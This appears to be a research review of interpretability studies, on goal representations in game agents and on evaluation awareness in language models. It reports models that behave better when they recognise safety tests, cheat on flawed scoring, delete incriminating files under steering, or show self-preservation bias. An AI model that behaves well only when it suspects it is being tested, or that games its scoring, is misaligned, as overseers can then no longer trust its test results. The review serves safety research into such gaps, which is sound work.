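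When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The 75% is less striking than it sounds. About 97% of all moves were optimal, so only about 2% were mistakes towards the key. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so aimless mistakes would often be towards the key. If the key was not on a shortest route, the 17% is better evidence, because aimless mistakes would rarely end on the key's square.

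In a second experiment, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. Each grid had a control with the same walls, start and goal but no key. Without the control, a low success rate could just mean the mazes were hard.

| | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key attracted the model and lowered its success rate. The evidence for the lower success rate is weak. Across about 100 pairs of runs, success differed by about four runs, which could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves rose slightly.

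A 50% baseline may not suit the first claim, because the model might take one path more often for another reason, such as a tendency to move right first. A better baseline could be how often the model crosses the same square in the control grids, where it is empty. Arghal and colleagues instead compared the squares visited with and without the key and found an average overlap of 65.6%. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs without a key could also take different paths.

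They suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed. It has a section on keys and doors, includes the rule that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, and shows at each step whether the model is carrying a key. Running the same grids without these instructions would help separate the two explanations.

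### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes labelled each square as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map was coarse, but the best guesses for the agent and the goal were less than two steps from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

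The model may also have taken some detours because its map of the grid was wrong. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one. However, more than one move is often optimal, so a wrong map would also make some wrong moves look right by chance.

None of this shows why the model went to the key. The probes had no label for keys, and these results come from grids without keys. Even a probe that located the key perfectly would show only that the model encodes a letter printed in its prompt.

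The researchers tried activation patching, but only with grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. Patching one of three layers never changed the model's action in 456 runs. Patching all layers always changed it, but this is less informative because replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, included keys. A probe could tell whether the model was carrying the key with 100% accuracy before reasoning and 89.5% after. The first figure is unsurprising, since the prompt contains the answer. Editing activations during the reasoning gave little control over the model's moves, whereas replacing its written reasoning with that from another decision usually changed the move to match. The model's preferred move typically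 settled about halfway through the reasoning, so an edit just before the answer may come too late.

### An experiment that could test the key

A better test would find the activations that mark the key as the next thing to fetch, and change only those. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, did this for programming tasks. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of operations to write as code, such as checking for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads whose output carried the next operation. Copying this output into a program in another language made the model write the same operation there about 87% of the time on average. (The AI judge also counted partial implementations.)

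They then hid the description of the next operation from every upper-layer head except the 122, and the model could usually still write the code. Hiding it from only the 122 did little harm, but hiding it from a larger set of 250 did a lot. The 122 heads were therefore nearly sufficient but not necessary, probably because other heads served as backups.

For the key, researchers could start with grids with a locked door and compare runs where the model still needs the key with runs where it already has the key. They would look for attention heads whose output, when swapped between these runs, changes whether the model goes to the key or the door.

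They would then use the grids with two paths. They would leave the key in the prompt, replace the output of these heads with its values from the matched grid without a key, and have the model write its reasoning again from the start. If "fetch the key" causes the detours, the model should cross the key's square only as often as in the control. Inserting the signal into runs that took the other path should make the model cross that square more often. Replacing the outputs of the same number of random heads should have neither effect. If the edit failed, the researchers would also need to check for backups, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with the larger set.

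### Three keys in a fixed order

Editing has worked better in a small game-playing network. In the game Heist, an agent may have to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. In 2026, a researcher trained an agent with five convolutional layers on Heist, then put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

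The agent may value keys for their own sake, or it may have learned a fixed order that was always right in training. In either case, it did not adjust to the missing locks.

The maze agent had channels that tracked the cheese, but the Heist agent mostly used the same channels for all its targets. The level of activation varied with the target, and a probe could identify the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy. The researcher tested whether the level matters by adding the same number to every activation in a late convolutional layer. Adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first 52% of the time.

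Activations in this layer are strongly negative around places the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects things. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during a game. Adding a positive number may therefore favour the green key by making the game look further along, as if the agent already had the blue key. This does not explain why subtracting favours the red key, which comes last.

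The researcher also ablated parts of the map by setting the activations in three arms to zero. The agent then always went to the fourth arm. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. The ablation therefore shows that the agent uses these activations to decide where to go, but not that they represent keys as goals. Zero is a normal value for these activations, but redirecting the agent through single channels mostly required values far outside the normal range. The single-channel results are therefore weaker evidence of how the agent ordinarily chooses.

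### Changing what a Craftax agent pursues

In Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft, many things are both means and ends. For example, an agent needs wood to make a crafting table, but it also earns a reward the first time it collects some. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find and edit the current goal of an agent with about 5 million weights.

The researcher trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the agent's raw observations, because what the agent sees and carries often makes its next step obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

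The comparison is not enough to support the researcher's conclusion that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. If the observation already determines the next goal, a probe on the observation will do well whether or not the agent represents that goal. A better test would use situations that look the same but lead the agent to different goals. The failed steering is also evidence only against the particular directions tried.

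Editing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each for a single task, such as killing cows, making torches or gathering coal. They then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on its task. Transplanting the weights for two tasks generally made the agent pursue both.

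The researcher interprets this as strengthening reflexes, such as approaching coal when it is visible, rather than redirecting a general ability to plan. The experiment shows that a small change in the weights can give the agent a new priority. It does not show that the same weights determined its priorities before, because the extra training could have built something new in them. One way to test that would be to set these weights to zero in the original agent and check whether it stops seeking coal but can still find its way and fight.

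## Evaluation awareness: do models act on the belief that they are being tested?

The rules about keys in its prompt may have led GPT-OSS-20B to a key it did not need. Signs that a task is a safety test might also change how a language model behaves. Developers run such tests before releasing a model, for example by giving it access to a company's files and a chance to delete evidence of wrongdoing. Models often write that the situation looks staged. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability encodes "this is a test" but may not use that information. Here, saying that a model "believes" it is being tested means that it encodes this information.

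Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if it depends on the model recognising the test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. It then misbehaves in 2% of all tests. If real tasks never look like tests to it, it will misbehave in 10% of comparable real situations, five times the rate measured in the tests.

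Evaluation awareness already complicates developers' safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, found low rates of deception but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of scenarios because the model often wrote that it recognised them, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

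### Measuring recognition

One way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it afterward. When the UK AI Security Institute did this, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the situation as a test 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures to show that counting a model's own remarks can miss cases where it recognizes a test. Asking has a different weakness, because the question suggests a possibility the model may not have considered during the test.

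*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes trained on a model's activations, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in testing and deployment contexts. The researchers compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or special tokens, since test prompts might be longer.

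These probes learn which kind of prompt a model received, not whether the model recognised it as a test. A model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, or mistake a real user's odd question for a test. To get labels for when a model recognises a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100 that behave this way. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning.

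The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, and when the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation.

| Prompts | X100 only | X100 and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment (temptations to misbehave) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

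Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They built their probes on the original Qwen model, so the probes could not have learned what the sign meant. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, and no method they tried was consistently better than chance.

The labels may explain some of this failure. In the last row of the table, the sign almost never appeared, even when the prompt included an explicit statement that the interaction was an evaluation. The model presumably encoded that statement but did not apply the rule about the sign in this kind of task. A probe that correctly detected recognition there would therefore score poorly. The sign is a better label for exam-like questions than for the scenarios that safety researchers most want to understand.

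### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) describes an experiment on whether the model uses this information. The researchers began with ten features from a sparse autoencoder. Over the later stages of training, four of them had become more active on tests for misbehaviour. People had labelled these four "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six in different ways, such as checking which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

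They also made four directions, each by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. One pair of prompts contrasted an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one having a conversation with a user, and another contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one.

The researchers then suppressed one direction at a time by steering against it at every position in the text. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent, and excluded garbled transcripts.

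The main test used 100 *honeypots*, artificial scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The researchers also ran the experiment on tests for research sabotage and financial crimes. The table includes the older Claude Sonnet 4's results for comparison where Anthropic reports them.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unmodified | Bad actions, unmodified | Bad actions, direction suppressed | Bad actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
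|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. The rate of bad actions was zero or 1% to 5% for most directions, and 8% to 9% at its highest. Suppressing ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones reduced mentions of tests less and produced no bad actions.

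The largest honeypot effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the highest of 14 results, because the random features produced no bad actions in up to 1,000 runs. The sabotage result is much less certain, since it consists of one or a few bad actions in 50 runs. If three bad actions were split at random between 50 suppressed and 50 unmodified runs, all three would fall in the suppressed group 12% of the time. The financial crimes result is also hard to interpret, because the model rarely mentioned a test there, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

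The random features are a useful but incomplete control for damage. They matched the autoencoder features in size but not the four directions made from prompts, which the researchers scaled separately. A random feature may also have little to do with the scenario. A stricter control would use features that are active in the same scenarios but represent other concepts, such as office work or computer files.

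Suppression raised the rate of bad actions more in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, in some cases to above the rate of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained some of the improvement in behaviour during training, but that the final model had also improved for other reasons.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 50 longer simulated conversations, in which another AI model set up situations and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Suppressing some of the directions increased concerning behaviour clearly more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

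### Does the model use these features without intervention?

Suppressing a feature shows how that change affects behaviour, but the feature may contribute little to ordinary differences in behaviour. To study those differences, Anthropic used the earlier version of the model to generate ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features that had grown during training predicted good or bad behaviour only weakly, though better than chance. Activations from the prompts alone predicted behaviour even more weakly.

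All ten responses to a honeypot share the same prompt and the same prompt activations, so the second prediction must come entirely from differences between honeypots. A scenario that looks more artificial might also offer a less tempting opportunity, and the model would then behave better for that reason rather than because it recognised a test.

Training may also have taught the model both to recognise this type of scenario and to respond well to it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that the honeypots resembled training data, and that the share of responses mentioning a test rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. If so, suppressing a feature might interfere with a learned response to honeypots, whether or not the model encodes them as tests.

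Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour as "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness", but did not conclude that the model was deceiving its testers. Recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The researchers also considered whether suppression had made the model reason less well. In one transcript with suppression, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, although it usually discussed this when it behaved badly without suppression.

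### Results from other models

Anthropic included suppression experiments in later assessments, such as its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). In June 2026, it reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

Anthropic used one AI to examine the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and a second to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. The second AI judged that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this does not show whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is also a judgement based on reading the activations rather than changing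 them.

Experiments on open models have had mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of two models. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, steering toward evaluation awareness reduced the bias from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of responses with words related to testing from 0.8% to 5.2%.

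This resembles the result with the cheese vector, which worked in only one direction. If the model rarely recognised the questions as a test, there was little awareness to remove, but adding some could still change its answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unspoken awareness was not masking a much higher bias on these questions, but weaker evidence that awareness would have no effect in a test the model did recognise.

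*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a positive result in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering three layers along a direction representing the distinction between test and deployment changed the results on three tasks, and random directions of the same size reproduced none of the effects. Steering also modestly lowered the model's general accuracy.

Other researchers have edited the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that removing mentions of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding them reduced it. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of open reasoning models in which similar edits had small effects at most. Editing written reasoning also cannot establish what happens when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

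### A model trained to behave differently in tests

To check whether suppression works, researchers need a model whose behaviour they already know, both during tests and in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. Type hints are labels for the kind of data a piece of code uses.

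Hua and colleagues first trained the model on documents that described it as using type hints in tests and explained how to recognise tests. They then had it practise and trained it further on its successful attempts. The resulting model used type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering could make it write code in a test as it would in deployment.

They had found the steering direction in the original model, before it learned anything about type hints, so the direction could not have picked up a link to type hints from that training. They also had not fitted the direction to produce the desired output, as the search for parasite features did. Type hints have no obvious connection with ethics or suspicion. A direction for suspicion might make Claude careless about deleting files, but there is no reason to expect it to remove type hints from code.

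The experiment shows that suppression can work when a model acts on recognizing a test. The researchers trained this model to act that way, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary models do.

### Test, fiction or suspicion

The Claude experiment is hard to interpret mainly because its directions may represent more than tests. None of the four features that grew during training is labelled as being about testing. In the longer conversations, the directions for "fake or suspicious content" and for fictional versus real scenarios both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. People can also mislabel features, as with the features for demographic groups.

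Suspicion is often a good reason to refuse. Suppose an employee asks a model to delete files just before an inspection. The model might refuse because the request looks like a test or because it looks like an attempt to hide fraud. If signs of a test and signs of fraud activate the same feature, suppressing that feature will weaken both reasons. The model may then delete the files, even if recognising a test played no part in its original refusal. Without the suppression, it could behave just as well in a real fraud as it did in the test.

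The effect of believing that a scenario is fictional is harder to predict. A model might play the villain because nobody would suffer, or it might refuse to play along. Suppressing "this is fictional" could therefore make its behaviour better or worse, which could exaggerate or hide the effect of suppressing "this is a test".

Anthropic also considered whether a direction might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought this unlikely because neither the contrasted prompts nor the features' labels referred to good or bad conduct. That is a reasonable argument against a direction that directly encodes ethics, but not against one that encodes suspicion, because suspicion can affect a model's conduct without representing conduct as good or bad.

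The prompts used to make a direction can also differ in unintended ways. Steering away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation with a user" may push the model towards the cheerful compliance of an ordinary chat. The suppressed model that deleted the files began by saying it would be happy to help. Anthropic noted that this contrast did not fit the scenario well, since the model was responding to an automated message, not to a user.

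Even "test" can be too broad a label. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably. A direction found in such a model might represent being graded, which can also happen outside safety tests.

### Changing only the cue

Matched prompts share a task and differ only in the information they contain about testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 such pairs to find a direction in each of six open models. Subtracting the activations of the two prompts in a pair removes much of what concerns the task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* varies a prompt's format and purpose separately, which can reveal whether a probe responds to multiple-choice questions even when they aren't part of a test.

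Researchers can also compare a model's behaviour on matched prompts, without choosing a feature. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. One version of the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and 7% with it, while the rates for Claude Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%.

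The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and the rest of the task stayed the same. However, peralice calls the result tentative and chose this prompt change because it had seemed the most informative in earlier work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task that was not designed to tempt it, so its good behaviour on the recognisable test did not extend to every task with a flawed scoring system.

The added line also gave the model two pieces of information, that it was in a test and that the test measured behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) separated the effects of these in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which tested how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially,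 in opposite directions.

They also found that all six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, a model might mistake an obstacle for part of a puzzle and try to get around it, when the test was whether it would stop. Test awareness can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer. The comparison with real use is less controlled than the comparison between prompts, because real tasks can differ from tests in many other ways.

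One could test which part of peralice's line mattered by replacing it with a line about a benchmark that measures speed, a line saying that the scenario is fictional, or a line saying that some of the files may be fake. If only the lines about testing reduce cheating, then fiction and suspicion are poor explanations for the change. But stating a cue openly may not have the same effect as leaving the model to infer it.

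The cues can also be hard to isolate in realistic scenarios. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Adding realistic names and emails to an implausible task may therefore do little to reduce awareness, and changing the instructions can alter both what the model recognises and how it reasons.

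An alternative is to test models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model respond to them. Models flagged these conversations as tests about as often as they flagged real traffic, which was not true of traditional tests. This method avoids suppressing anything inside the model, but it measures behaviour only in the kinds of situation that users have already produced.

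Combining matched prompts with suppression would test the Claude result more directly. For example, if Fable 5.2 does not suspect a test without the extra line, different effects of suppression would produce different patterns in its cheating rates.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression, as measured | 34% | 7% |
| Suppression removes only test recognition | 34% | 34% |
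| Suppression makes the model less cautious in general | Above 34% | Above 7% |

In the second row, suppression cancels the effect of the line and doesn't change how often the model cheats on the other prompt. In the third, it also increases cheating when there is no test to recognise. If the model sometimes suspects a test even without the line, the values in the first column could rise in both cases, so researchers would need prompts that it rarely takes for tests. They would also need to avoid suppressing the direction so strongly that the model nearly always cheats, because cheating rates would then be similar on both prompts whatever the direction represented.
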